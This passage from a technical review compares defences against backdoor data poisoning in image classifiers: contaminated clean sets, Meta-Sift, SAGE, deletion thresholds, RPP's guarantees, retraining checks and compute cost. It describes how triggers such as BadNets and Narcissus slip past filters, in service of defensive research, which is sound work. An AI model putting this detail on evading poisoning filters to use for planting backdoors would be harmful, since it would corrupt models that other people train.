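| Neural Cleanse | attack success rate | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU | attack success rate | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
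| MW-Net | clean accuracy | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |

(The area under the ROC curve is the probability that MNTD rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one.)

I-BAU works much like Neural Cleanse but stamps its reconstructed trigger on fewer of the clean images, as Zeng and colleagues explain. A few real poisoned images with the attacker's label can therefore undo the repair more easily.

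According to the paper's summary, less than 1% poison in the clean set is dangerous, and *SAGE* repeats this for all five defences. The table supports it only for I-BAU. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse failed at 3%, and MW-Net lost nine points of accuracy at 20%. The frequency detector's failure may also depend on which poisoned image gets into the clean set. In a later test in the same paper, the clean set was a random sample of data with 5% poison, so it should have contained about five poisoned images, yet the detector found 44.9% of the BadNets poison. With four other triggers, it found between 0.2% and 53.4%.

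ASSET is similarly fragile. Pan and colleagues added BadNets images to its clean set of 1,000 while 5% of the training data was poisoned.

| Poisoned images in the clean set | Detection rate (%) | Poisoned images missed, of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5 | 13 |
| 1 | 85.4 | 365 |
| 5 | 78.7 | 533 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2,496 |

They conclude that ten poisoned images make the detection ineffective. By the standard of the running example, one is enough, because the detector then misses 365 poisoned images, and that many can create a working backdoor. In ASSET, the upward and downward pushes on the trigger should cancel only when poison is as common in the clean set as in the suspect data, which here would take 50 images. Evidently, the detector starts treating the trigger as a feature of clean images with far fewer.

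A rough calculation suggests that confusion training is also sensitive to stamped images in the clean set. In the running example, stamped images make up 0.3% of the suspect batches, which carry 5% of the weight, so the label "airplane" gets a weight of 0.015% on stamped images. Each stamped image in a clean set of 2,000 makes up 0.05% of the confusion batches, which carry the other 95%. The backdoored network classifies these images as airplanes, so the defender gives each one of the nine other labels, and each of those labels gains about 0.0053% per image. With three stamped images, every wrong label outweighs "airplane", and the first model minimizes its loss by unlearning the trigger. Later rounds would tolerate more stamped images because poison makes up a larger share of their data, but only if the first cuts don't remove that poison.

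### Inspecting by hand

The obvious remedy is to have people inspect the images. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one set per attack, with 100 poisoned images at the same positions in every set. Three people inspected each set, and nobody saw more than one. A web page showed them each image with its label, and they decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

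| What the attack changes | Attacks tested | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% |

The inspectors also rejected 9.1% of the clean images. Rejecting a random tenth of the images would miss 90% of the poison, so the professionals did little better than chance against clean-label attacks. They mostly noticed wrong labels rather than triggers. The study used only CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and Zeng and colleagues leave open how people would do with sharper images.

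In the running example, if inspectors miss 10.8% of the stamped cats, inspection raises the chance that 2,000 images are all clean from 0.2% to 52%, and the chance for 250 images from 47% to 92%. A second inspector would help if the two made different mistakes. Inspection would help much less against Narcissus at its usual rate of 0.05%, raising the chance for 2,000 images only from 37% to about 42%. These figures may be optimistic, because people who see one altered image in 300 may be less alert than people who see one in ten.

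### Sifting automatically

Zeng and colleagues also tried five automatic methods that rank images by how unusual they are, and kept the least unusual ones. None reliably produced a clean set, and several did worse than a random draw. One method reconstructs a typical image of each class from a model trained on the suspect data and keeps the images closest to it. Against Narcissus, all 100 images it chose for the target class were poisoned, probably because the Narcissus trigger is optimised to look typical of that class.

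Their own method, Meta-Sift, uses the fact that a model trained only on clean data predicts the labels of poisoned samples badly. Such a model has never seen a white square, so it gives a stamped cat a low probability of being an airplane, and the loss is high. If some of the stamped cats are in its training data, it learns the rule and the loss on the others falls. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split of the dataset in which a model trained on one part does worst on the other. If *vᵢ* is 1 for a sample *zᵢ* in the training part and 0 for one in the held-out part, the task is to choose *v* so as to maximise

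Σ (1 − *vᵢ*) *L*(θ(*v*), *zᵢ*), where θ(*v*) minimises Σ *vᵢ* *L*(θ, *zᵢ*)

Here *L* is the loss and θ(*v*) is the model trained on the training part.

Trying every split is impossible, since 50,000 images allow 2^50,000 of them. Zeng and colleagues let each *vᵢ* take any value between 0 and 1, so that they can improve the weights gradually. They also don't adjust 50,000 separate weights. A small network with 100 hidden units takes a sample's current loss and returns its weight, and only this network has to be trained. The procedure runs as follows:

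1. Train a classifier for one pass over the data with every weight at 1.
2. In a second pass, take a trial training step on each batch with the current weights. Adjust the weight network according to the held-out loss after that step, then repeat the step with the new weights.
3. Do all this five times with different random seeds, which gives five pairs of a classifier and a weight network.
4. Make five randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the dataset, and let each pair assign weights to one copy.
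5. Average the five weights of each image and keep the highest-ranked images in every class.

The copies help because predictions for clean images usually change little under small disturbances, so an image that keeps a high weight in all five is more likely to be clean. It also matters that all weights start at 1 and that training stops after one pass. A model trained only on poison would also do badly on clean data, so the objective alone cannot be used to tell which part is clean. Stopping early leaves most of the data in the training part, which is the clean part only if poison is in the minority.

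### Precision, yield and limits

In the main test on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 100 images per class under twelve attacks, nine of them backdoors. None of the selected images was poisoned in any of three runs. The same was true on traffic signs, celebrity faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, excluding attacks that did not work on those datasets. On CIFAR-10, the result also held when Zeng and colleagues lowered the poisoned share of the target class to between 1% and 9% or raised it to 40%.

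The low poisoning rates are a weaker test than they look. If 1% of a class is poisoned, 100 random images from it are all clean 37% of the time. For a single attack, three selections in a row with no poisoned images would happen by chance about 5% of the time, but this would hardly ever happen for all the attacks together.

Meta-Sift is this precise only when it selects a small part of the dataset. Zeng and colleagues put the safe amount at about 5%, which is too little to train a good final model. On traffic signs, the selection stayed nearly pure up to about 2,000 images under the Narcissus attack and 4,000 under targeted label changes. The safe amount also depends on the settings. For CIFAR-10 with 5% BadNets poison, the largest pure selection was 1,550 images with one pair of networks, 5,170 with five and 5,330 with ten. Without the disturbed copies, it was 280.

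Meta-Sift fails when half of a class is poisoned. In that setting, roughly one in eight to one in three of the images it selected were poisoned, which is 24% to 63% of the rate in a random draw.

Zeng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and adds noise to the poisoned images. One version of the noise lowered the images' average loss under a model trained on clean data from 5.1 to 0.0015. Another made trained copies of the networks select only poisoned images for the target class. When the defender ran Meta-Sift from scratch on the altered data, the 1,000 images it selected still contained no poison. This is a real test for BadNets, which still succeeded about 90% of the time with the noise, but not for Narcissus, because the noise had cut its success rate from 100% to below 10%.

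*SAGE* used Meta-Sift to remove poisoned images rather than select clean ones, deleting the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift ranked lowest. On CIFAR-10, this removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images. The top-ranked images may still be clean, but the test shows that the ranking can't replace a filter.

### Is sifting circular?

Meta-Sift can find clean images in a poisoned dataset, but a separate filter is still useful because it does a harder task. The filter has to classify every image, including odd-looking clean ones, while Meta-Sift can skip any doubtful image and still succeed if it leaves out 95% of the data. Using Meta-Sift's selection to start a more complete filter is therefore not circular.

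A clean set sifted from the suspect training data provides no independent evidence of what is clean, and its errors are likely to coincide with the filter's. The poison most likely to pass Meta-Sift resembles clean data, which also makes it the hardest for the filter to detect. Once this poison is in the clean set, the filter learns from it to accept the rest. Defenders can avoid this risk by using photographs they took themselves.

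Cover samples are a particular worry because their labels are correct, so a model trained on clean data may predict them well and Meta-Sift could rank them as clean. The tests did not include TaCT, Adap-Patch or Adap-Blend.

A sifted set may also be too typical. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Meta-Sift picks especially consistent images, which seems to help when repairing models. Across five triggers, I-BAU left attack success rates of 4.5% to 10.7% with sifted images and 5.3% to 18.8% with ordinary clean ones. With a random sample of the poisoned data, it left more than 93%. The same bias could harm a filter, because unusual clean images would have no counterpart in the clean set and might be mistaken for poison. Qi and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both cite Meta-Sift as a way to obtain a clean set, but neither group tried it.

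### How many images each method needs

| Method | Clean images in the main CIFAR-10 tests | Other sizes tried | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 2,000 | 250 to 1,000 | no |
| ASSET | 1,000 | 10 to 5,000 | no |
| SCR | 30 per class | 3 to 50 per class | yes |

With fewer clean images, confusion training still finds the poison but deletes more clean data. Qi and colleagues ran it with 250 clean images against eleven attacks. It detected 84.3% to 100% of the poison, and after retraining no attack succeeded more than 5.2% of the time. The false removal rate ranged from 2.0% against SIG to 21.4% against Adap-Blend, where the filter deleted about 10,700 clean images. With 2,000 clean images, the highest false removal rate was 3.5%.

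Clean accuracy nevertheless stayed between 91.7% and 92.7%. On a dataset without poison, the filter deleted 12.5% of the images with the smaller clean set and only 2.2% with the larger one, but accuracy was almost the same, at 92.1% and 92.2%. CIFAR-10 evidently has enough images that losing this many barely affects accuracy, but that may not be true of a dataset with few examples per class.

ASSET needs even fewer clean images. With only ten, Pan and colleagues still detected 98.2% of the BadNets poison and all of the Blend poison, with false removal rates of 1.0% and 0.2%. Increasing the clean set from 1,000 images to 5,000 barely changed the results. But both attacks poisoned 5% of the data, and detecting rarer poison might require more information about the clean images.

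SCR requires labelled references for each class, so the number it needs grows with the number of classes. It used 30 per class on Tiny ImageNet, slightly more than sifting would supply, because 5% of a class with 500 images is only 25.

Given these figures and the contamination results, a small clean set that the defender has checked thoroughly seems better than a large unchecked one. ASSET's detection rate falls by about one percentage point when the clean set shrinks from 1,000 images to ten, but by fourteen points when just one of the 1,000 images is poisoned.

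### Using known poison as well

*SAGE* takes this preference furthest. Its verified set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, with two clean ones from each class and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. The argument for including poisoned images is that they show which unusual features indicate poisoning, whereas a filter with only clean images has to treat anything unusual as suspect.

Training a detector on 22 images would only memorise them, so SAGE trains nothing on them. It uses a network trained on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together, and compares every suspect image with the 22 references. If sim(*i*, *j*) is the cosine similarity between the features of suspect image *i* and reference *j*, the score is

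*ĝᵢ* = Σ exp(τ sim(*i*, *j*)) *gⱼ* / Σ exp(τ sim(*i*, *j*))

where *gⱼ* is 1 for a poisoned reference and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how strongly the nearest references dominate. The score is the poisoned references' share of the total weight, and SAGE deletes images that score at least 0.5. On average, each of the two poisoned references must therefore weigh ten times as much as each of the twenty clean ones.

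The main tests used clean-label attacks without a trigger, which make the model misclassify one particular test image. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and also deleted about 270 to 510 clean ones. The attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images.

Backdoors proved harder. The tests covered Narcissus and three versions of Wicked Oddities, which uses a standard trigger but selects the target-class images most useful to poison. All four attacks poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

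| Attack | No defence | SAGE | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 27.2 | 89.6 | 80.7 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 46.2 | 56.1 | 56.8 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 34.0 | 76.1 | 76.1 |

SAGE did best on the three Wicked attacks in this table, but their success rates all stayed above 20%, the limit Qi and colleagues set for a successful defence. SAGE also started with two poisoned images that somebody had already found, an advantage the other filters lacked.

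Finding the poisoned images may take the most work. *SAGE* argues that reliable verification requires careful study of each image and that the work grows with the number of images, but it doesn't measure how much is needed. If an expert checks random images and never makes a mistake, finding two poisoned ones takes 2/*p* images on average, where *p* is the fraction poisoned. That is 200 images at the 1% rate in these tests, 667 in the running example and 4,000 for Narcissus at its usual rate. By then, the expert would also have verified about as many clean images as confusion training or ASSET needs. SAGE therefore saves work mainly when poisoned images are already known from another source, such as the investigation of an earlier attack.

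The choice of clean images also matters. In a separate test, SAGE deleted about 180 to 220 clean images when given two from each class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when given the same total number drawn at random regardless of class. With the random set, it also needed about five known poisoned images instead of two to find most of the other poisoned images.

The method also relies on the expert to identify clean images correctly. If one of the twenty "clean" references is poisoned and resembles a suspect image as closely as the two known poisoned images do, SAGE will flag the suspect only if the other nineteen references' combined weight is no more than half the limit that applies when all twenty are clean. *SAGE* did not test such mistakes. It also leaves open what happens when an attacker makes the poisoned images less alike, so that two of them no longer represent the rest.

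### A checklist for a clean set

1. **Could the attacker have altered it?** Images from an independent source are safest. For images drawn from the suspect data, calculate (1 − *p*)ⁿ for the lowest poisoning rate that would still be dangerous.
2. **What would the inspection have caught?** Hide some images with known triggers among those to be inspected, including some with correct labels, and count how many the inspectors miss.
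3. **Does it match the training data?** Compare image size, compression, camera and subject. If a small classifier can easily tell the clean set from the suspect data, the two probably differ in more than poison.
4. **Does it cover every class?** Draw the same number from each class, and include unusual examples as well as typical ones.
5. **Is it large enough for the chosen filter, and no larger than the defender can check?** For CIFAR-10, 250 images are enough for confusion training if the loss of up to a fifth of the clean data is acceptable.
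6. **Do two halves give the same answer?** Run the filter once with each half. If the two runs flag very different images, one half may be contaminated or too small.
7. **Is the amount flagged plausible?** A filter that wants to delete most of the dataset probably has the wrong kind of clean set.

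## Choosing what to remove, retraining and checking the result

Once every training image has a score, the defender has to choose a cutoff for deletion. Deleting too few images leaves enough poison for a working backdoor, while deleting too many discards good data, possibly most of it from one class. The defender can't observe either error directly, so every rule for choosing the cutoff relies on an assumption.

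### Rules for turning scores into deletions

Spectral Signatures uses the simplest rule, a quota. It deletes 1.5 times the guessed number of poisoned images from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class is the target. In the running example, with a correct guess of 150, it deletes 225 images from each of ten classes, or 2,250 in all. SPECTRE, as Qi and colleagues ran it, deletes only from the five most suspicious classes, or 1,125 images. They gave both filters the true poisoning rate and measured false removal rates of 4.2% and 2.0% respectively, which match this arithmetic.

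Underestimating the number of poisoned images can leave some in the data, while overestimating it removes clean images unnecessarily. If there are 150 poisoned images but the defender expects 50, the filter deletes 75 per class, so at least half of the poisoned images remain even if the ranking is perfect. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures deleted 15.0% of the images, which corresponds to an assumed poisoning rate of 1%. Against WaNet with 5% of the data poisoned, the deletion quota reached a cap of half of each class. The filter deleted 48.0% of the clean images, and clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%.

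Clustering methods assume that the poisoned images form their own cluster, instead of requiring a guess at how many there are. Activation Clustering splits each class in two and, in Qi and colleagues' version, deletes any cluster that holds less than 35% of the class. This rule also assumes that the poison is the smaller cluster. If 2,500 poisoned images join the 500 clean ones in a CIFAR-100 class, the clean images form the smaller cluster, so the rule deletes them and keeps the poison. The method also splits unpoisoned classes in two, so it can delete a harmless minority, such as airplanes photographed from below.

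Pan and colleagues designed a deletion rule for ASSET that needs no estimate of the poisoning rate. They set aside the half of the images with the highest losses, fit a bell curve to the losses of the other half, and delete every image whose loss is so high that the curve's density there is below 10⁻⁶. Fitting two bell curves, one for clean images and one for poisoned ones, fails when poison is rare because both curves tend to fit the clean data. Their rule assumes that at most half of the dataset is poisoned and that clean losses lie close together. If the losses of an unpoisoned dataset followed a bell curve with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, the rule would delete about 0.5% to 1% of the dataset. A longer upper tail would increase that percentage.

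SCR decides in two steps. It first screens for classes whose residuals share an unusually strong shift, which assumes a single target class, and then sets a threshold within each suspicious class from the clean references. Yang and colleagues reconstruct each reference from the others, since a reference that could use itself would have almost no residual. If the *m* references in a class have a mean score *s̄* and a standard deviation *d*, the threshold is

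*s̄* + *t* · *d* · √(1 + 1/*m*)

where *t* is the 99th percentile of Student's t-distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution allows for the error in estimating a mean and a spread from a few samples. With 30 references, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With three it is 8.0, which helps to explain why SCR detects less with very small clean sets.

In theory, the threshold flags 1% of the clean images in a suspicious class, or about 50 in CIFAR-10. But SCR deleted about 960 on average, because it estimates the direction of the shift from the same images it then scores.

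The table shows how each rule affects unpoisoned CIFAR-10. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a model trained on all the data reached 94.1% clean accuracy.

| Filter | Rule | What the defender must know or assume | Images deleted | Clean accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | quota in every class | number of poisoned images | 15.0% | 91.3% |
| SPECTRE | quota in half of the classes | number of poisoned images | 7.5% | 92.0% |
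| Activation Clustering | delete small clusters | poison is a separate minority of its class | 3.5% | 91.6% |
| SCAn | delete one group in classes that split in two | most classes are clean | 2.4% | 92.8% |
| Confusion training | delete images that still fit their labels, in suspicious classes | poison stays learnable | 2.2% | 92.2% |
| ASSET | bell curve fitted to the lower half | at most half of the data is poisoned | 0.5–1% (calculated) | – |
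| SCR | class screening, then a t threshold | one target class | none | unchanged |

### What RPP certifies

Lin and colleagues designed their filter, randomized probability perturbation (RPP), around a threshold with a proven limit on false removals. They train a first model in the ordinary way, add random noise to each image three times, and measure how much the predictions change. If *pₖ*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to class *k* and ε is the noise, the score is

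Δ*P*(*x*) = average over the noisy copies of maxₖ |*pₖ*(*x*) − *pₖ*(*x* + ε)|

A strong trigger should keep the prediction stable under noise, so a low score suggests that an image is poisoned. The defender calculates the same score for 100 clean calibration images and flags every training image that scores at or below the sixth-lowest calibration score.

The limit follows from a counting argument. If a clean training image is interchangeable with the 100 calibration images, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in their joint ranking, so it lands among the lowest six with a probability of 6/101, or 5.9%. The general bound is α + 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration images and α, here 5%, is a rate that the defender chooses. At a rate of 5.9%, even an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 would lose about 3,000 images. The bound holds only on average over calibration sets, and one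 particular set of 100 images can easily give a rate of 4% or 8%.

It is hard to meet the condition that the images are interchangeable. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, false removal rates ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%, depending on how unequal the classes were. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues gave the calibration set the same class proportions as the training data, and the rates were 5.8%, 3.0% and 7.0% when the largest class was one, two and ten times the size of the others. On a balanced set of house-number photographs, the rate was still 11.6%. One likely reason is that the first model was trained on the suspect images but not on the calibration images, so its predictions for the suspect images are steadier and their scores lower.

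Lin and colleagues also state a guarantee of detection. RPP is supposed to catch every poisoned image whose trigger, written as a list of pixel changes δ, has a length of at least

σ(Φ⁻¹(*p* − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(*q*))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p* is the triggered image's target-class probability, ζ is the threshold, and *q* is an upper limit on how often the untriggered image is assigned to the target class under noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. The theorem also assumes that noise lowers the target-class probability of triggered images, which held for at least 99.6% of those Lin and colleagues checked. With σ = 1, *p* = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, the required length is 1.26. A white square of 3 by 3 pixels that raises every colour value by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a length of 2.6.

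However, the proof does not support the guarantee. It assumes that the trigger is detected, meaning that its score is no higher than ζ, and derives the minimum length from that. It therefore shows that RPP misses every trigger shorter than the minimum, but not that it catches every longer one. RPP could still miss a long trigger whose effect is fragile under noise.

The stronger reason to use RPP is its performance on unbalanced data. It evaluates each image separately, whereas many other filters rely on statistics of whole classes. On CIFAR-10 with one large class and nine small ones, its average detection rate over ten attacks was 91.2% when the large class was twice the size of the others and 71.3% when it was a hundred times the size. Confusion training averaged 74.8% and 3.7%. RPP's false removals averaged 10.8% at the smaller imbalance and 13.2% at the larger.

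### Most of what goes is clean

If a filter catches all 150 poisoned images in the running example and wrongly removes 2% of the 49,850 clean ones, it deletes 150 + 997 = 1,147 images, of which only 13% are poisoned. The poisoning rate affects this share more than the filter's quality does.

| Poisoned images in 50,000 | Clean images deleted at 2% | Poisoned share of all deletions |
|---|---|---|
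| 25 (0.05%) | 1,000 | 2% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 997 | 13% |
| 500 (1%) | 990 | 34% |
| 2,500 (5%) | 950 | 72% |

Half of the deletions would be poison only if the false removal rate were about as low as the poisoning rate. The number of deletions is also a poor sign of an attack, since the same filter would delete 1,000 images from a clean dataset.

Removing the 997 clean images will hardly harm the final model if they come evenly from all ten classes, since each class loses only about 100 of its 5,000 images. If they all come from the target class, airplanes, that class loses a fifth of its images. Filters that screen classes tend to concentrate removals in this way. The results on unpoisoned data suggest that how the removals are distributed matters more than their total number. Activation Clustering deleted less than a quarter as many images as Spectral Signatures but reduced accuracy almost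 as much, presumably because it removed whole clusters of similar pictures.

When classes are unequal in size, wrong deletions can badly damage the small ones. If the largest class has 5,000 images and the smallest 25, deleting ten clean images hardly affects the largest but removes 40% of the smallest. The filter may also make more wrong deletions in rare classes, because the first model has seen few examples of them and represents them badly. Imbalance also helps attackers. Lin and colleagues relabelled images from small classes as the largest one in a set of handwritten digits, and at the most extreme imbalance 18 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate above 95%. The poison in that attack is in the largest class, which can lose some clean images without much harm, so the danger is that the filter flags a small class by mistake.

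### The survivors decide

A defender can infer little about the final model from the detection rate without also knowing how much poison the attack needs. In their comparison of poisoning rates, Pan and colleagues count a defence as failed if more than 30 poisoned images remain, because they found that this many can still give an attack success rate above 30%. In the running example, leaving 30 poisoned images corresponds to a detection rate of 80%, the threshold at which Qi and colleagues call a filter successful.

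The next table sets detection against the outcome of retraining in Pan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10.

| Filter | Attack | Detection rate | Poisoned images missed | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | WaNet | 82.2% | 890 of 5,000 | 2.1% |
| SPECTRE | ISSBA | 80.2% | 99 of 500 | 14.0% |
| Beatrix | BadNets | 93.8% | 155 of 2,500 | 55.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | BadNets | 95.6% | 109 of 2,500 | 48.4% |
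| Spectral Signatures | Blend | 99.8% | 6 of 2,500 | 10.7% |
| Beatrix | Narcissus | 12.0% | 22 of 25 | 90.4% |

Spectral Signatures found almost 96% of the poisoned images in the BadNets attack, but the backdoor still worked about half the time after retraining. Beatrix missed eight times as many poisoned images in the WaNet attack, yet retraining removed the backdoor because WaNet needs about a thousand poisoned images to work.

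So 30 is a warning level for common patch and overlay attacks, not a general limit. In Qi and colleagues' tests, SPECTRE left about 33 of 150 Adap-Patch images in the data, and the attack success rate after retraining was 1.1%. A detector that looks for unusual frequencies left about 52, and the rate was 98.5%. The success rate can evidently rise very steeply over a narrow range in the number of poisoned images left, and it may also depend on which images are left. Against Blend, the frequency detector missed about 14 of 150 images and the attack succeeded 33.7% of the time, while Spectral Signatures missed about 12 and the rate was 7.3%.

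A defender choosing between two thresholds should usually pick the one that removes more images, at least when the dataset has many images per class. Wrongly deleting another 500 images from CIFAR-10 might lower accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point, whereas missing another 20 poisoned images could restore the backdoor.

### SCR against perfect and random removal

Deleting enough data at random would also weaken an attack, so a low attack success rate after filtering does not by itself prove that the filter removed the right data. Yang and colleagues tested this by retraining ResNet18 on four versions of each dataset: the output of SCR, a version with as many images deleted from each class as SCR had deleted but chosen at random, a version with all the poison and nothing else removed, and the original dataset before any attack. The figures are averages in percent.

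| Dataset | Training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy within the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random removal | 94.6 | 93.6 | 92.6 |
| | SCR | 94.6 | 0.5 | 93.0 |
| | perfect removal | 94.9 | 1.1 | 95.3 |
| | never poisoned | 95.0 | – | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | random removal | 74.3 | 66.5 | 74.8 |
| | SCR | 74.8 | 0.1 | 86.3 |
| | perfect removal | 74.6 | 0.2 | 89.9 |
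| | never poisoned | 74.5 | – | 87.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | random removal | 62.9 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| | SCR | 63.1 | 0.1 | 85.8 |
| | perfect removal | 63.0 | 1.1 | 88.2 |
| | never poisoned | 63.0 | – | 82.0 |

Random removal left the backdoors working, so SCR's success comes from deleting the right images. Random removal did weaken the attacks on the two datasets with small classes. Poison often made up half or more of the target class in those datasets, so random deletions from that class removed a lot of it, but they also removed clean images that the class needed.

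SCR's accuracy within the target class is 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points below that of perfect removal, but overall accuracy barely reflects this loss. On CIFAR-10, losing 2.3 points in one of ten classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.23 points, and on CIFAR-100, losing 3.6 points in one of 100 classes lowers it by less than 0.04. The missing clean images may also explain why SCR's attack success rates are lower than those of perfect removal, because a model that is less likely to predict "airplane" mislabels fewer images as airplanes through ordinary error.

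Training on the unpoisoned dataset is a less useful baseline for target-class accuracy. It gives lower accuracy than perfect removal on all three datasets, by as much as 6.2 points on Tiny ImageNet, although it should do at least as well. Tiny ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so 6.2 points is about three images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 per class, so its 2.3-point gap between SCR and perfect removal is the most reliable of the three.

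### Why the final model starts from scratch

The first model has already learned that a white square means "airplane", and that rule stays in the network after the stamped images are deleted from the dataset. Continuing to train this model on the filtered data would take less compute than a second full training, but with the stamped images gone, nothing in the data would contradict the rule. Any stamped images the filter missed would reinforce it, and they need far less influence to preserve an existing backdoor than to create one in a new network.

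Repairing a backdoored model can leave the backdoor in place. Besides fine-pruning, which left the patch backdoor intact, Qi and colleagues tested neural attention distillation. This method trains a copy of the backdoored model on clean images for ten epochs, then trains the original for another twenty to imitate the copy's inner activations. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of BadNets to 2.7% but left that of the Dynamic attack at 35.1%, and clean accuracy fell to between 82% and 88%. Retraining after confusion training gave clean accuracy of at least 92.2%. The comparison is not quite fair to continued training, because the repair methods had only a small clean set, while a filtered dataset has tens of thousands of images. More clean data would probably help preserve accuracy more than it would help remove the backdoor.

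Confusion training leaves no choice anyway, since its first model misclassifies ordinary images on purpose.

### Checking a model without knowing the trigger

The defender can measure the final model's accuracy on trusted images that were not used in the filtering. The defender should do this for each class separately, because an average over all classes can hide the damage from wrong deletions. As in the running example, measuring accuracy on these images does not reveal a backdoor.

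Neural Cleanse scans a model for the backdoor itself. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class, and it suspects a class if the pattern is unusually small. In Qi and colleagues' tests on unfiltered models, the scan and the repair that follows it removed the BadNets and Trojan backdoors but left attack success rates of 82.7% for SIG, 90.8% for WaNet and 82.9% for Adap-Blend, about the same as before. These figures do not show whether the scan missed the target class or the repair failed, but either way, a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean.

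The defender may learn more from the deleted images. The final model has never trained on them, so the defender can compare its predictions with their labels. In the running example with 2% false removals, the predictions of a final model with 93.2% clean accuracy should differ from the labels for about 68 of the 997 clean images, or somewhat more if the filter deleted unusually difficult ones. If the backdoor is gone, they should also differ for nearly all 150 stamped images, because the model classifies them as cats or trucks, not airplanes. More than two thirds of the roughly 217 mismatched images would be poisoned, compared with 13% of all deletions. A person looking through them would probably notice the white square.

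None of the studies cited here tested this check. It would miss the stamped images if the backdoor survived, because the model would still call them airplanes. It would also miss the poisoned images in a clean-label attack, because their labels are correct and a clean model would agree with them.

A defender who finds a trigger can estimate its attack success rate by stamping it on trusted images from other classes and counting how many more of them the model then assigns to the target class. This estimate may be too low if the training data contain only a weakened version of the trigger, as with Adap-Blend.

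## Counting the cost of training more than once

Anyone who trains on untrusted data pays for one training in any case. Filtering adds the cost of a first model, and some methods train several. A convenient unit for comparing them is the full run, one ordinary training of a given network on the whole unfiltered dataset. For a single dataset,

cost = *F* + *D* + *R*

where *F* is the cost of the first model, *D* that of the detector, including any extra training it needs, and *R* that of the final model.

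For a post-hoc filter on images, *F* is 1. *D* is close to 0 because extracting features takes a single pass over the data without weight updates, whereas Qi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs, or passes. *R* is just under 1 because the filter has deleted some images. The total is about 2 full runs, compared with about 3 for confusion training.

### Where the third run comes from

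Each of confusion training's six rounds starts with an ordinary training on fewer images than the round before. If training time is proportional to the number of images, these six trainings cost

1 + 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/50 + 1/100 = 1.77

full runs, which Qi and colleagues round up to two. They also timed the whole filter on a single graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti, and timed Spectral Signatures for comparison. Spectral Signatures trains one network and does little else, so its time is a fair estimate of a full run. Neither measurement includes the final training, which the last two rows of the table add.

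| Minutes | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures, filter only (measured) | 77 | 41 |
| Confusion training, filter only (measured) | 150 | 93 |
| Spectral Signatures with final training (calculated) | 154 | 82 |
| Confusion training with final training (calculated) | 227 | 134 |

With the final training, confusion training costs 2.9 full runs on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on GTSRB.

### How much the confusion steps add

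The sum of 1.77 leaves out the confusion steps, the 6,000 steps per round in which the defender mixes in wrongly labelled clean images. Qi and colleagues compare these to several epochs of fine-tuning and consider them to need much less computation than the ordinary trainings. For comparison, a full run with their CIFAR-10 settings of 128 images per batch and 200 epochs takes about 78,000 steps.

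| Round | Images | Steps of ordinary training | Confusion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 78,100 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 39,100 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 15,600 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 3,100 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 6,000 |
| 6 | 500 | 800 | 6,000 |
| Total | | 138,300 | 36,000 |

The comparison with fine-tuning suits the first round, where 6,000 steps amount to about 15 epochs. But ordinary training takes fewer steps from round to round while the number of confusion steps doesn't fall, and from the fourth round on there are more confusion steps than ordinary ones. Over all rounds, the confusion steps are equal to 46% of the steps in a full training run. Each confusion step also processes two batches, one suspect and one clean. If both held 128 images, the confusion steps would take 92% of the computation of a full training run, and the filter alone would take as much as about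 2.7 full runs.

The measured times suggest a smaller share. On CIFAR-10, 1.77 full runs take about 136 of the 150 minutes, leaving 14 minutes for the confusion steps, or 18% of a full run. On GTSRB, the same subtraction leaves 20 minutes. The two remainders are similar, as expected for the same number of steps on images of the same size. But 20 minutes is half of a full run on GTSRB, so the confusion steps are not minor there. Qi and colleagues trained on GTSRB's 39,211 images for 100 epochs, so a full run is only about 30,600 steps, fewer than the 36,000 confusion steps.

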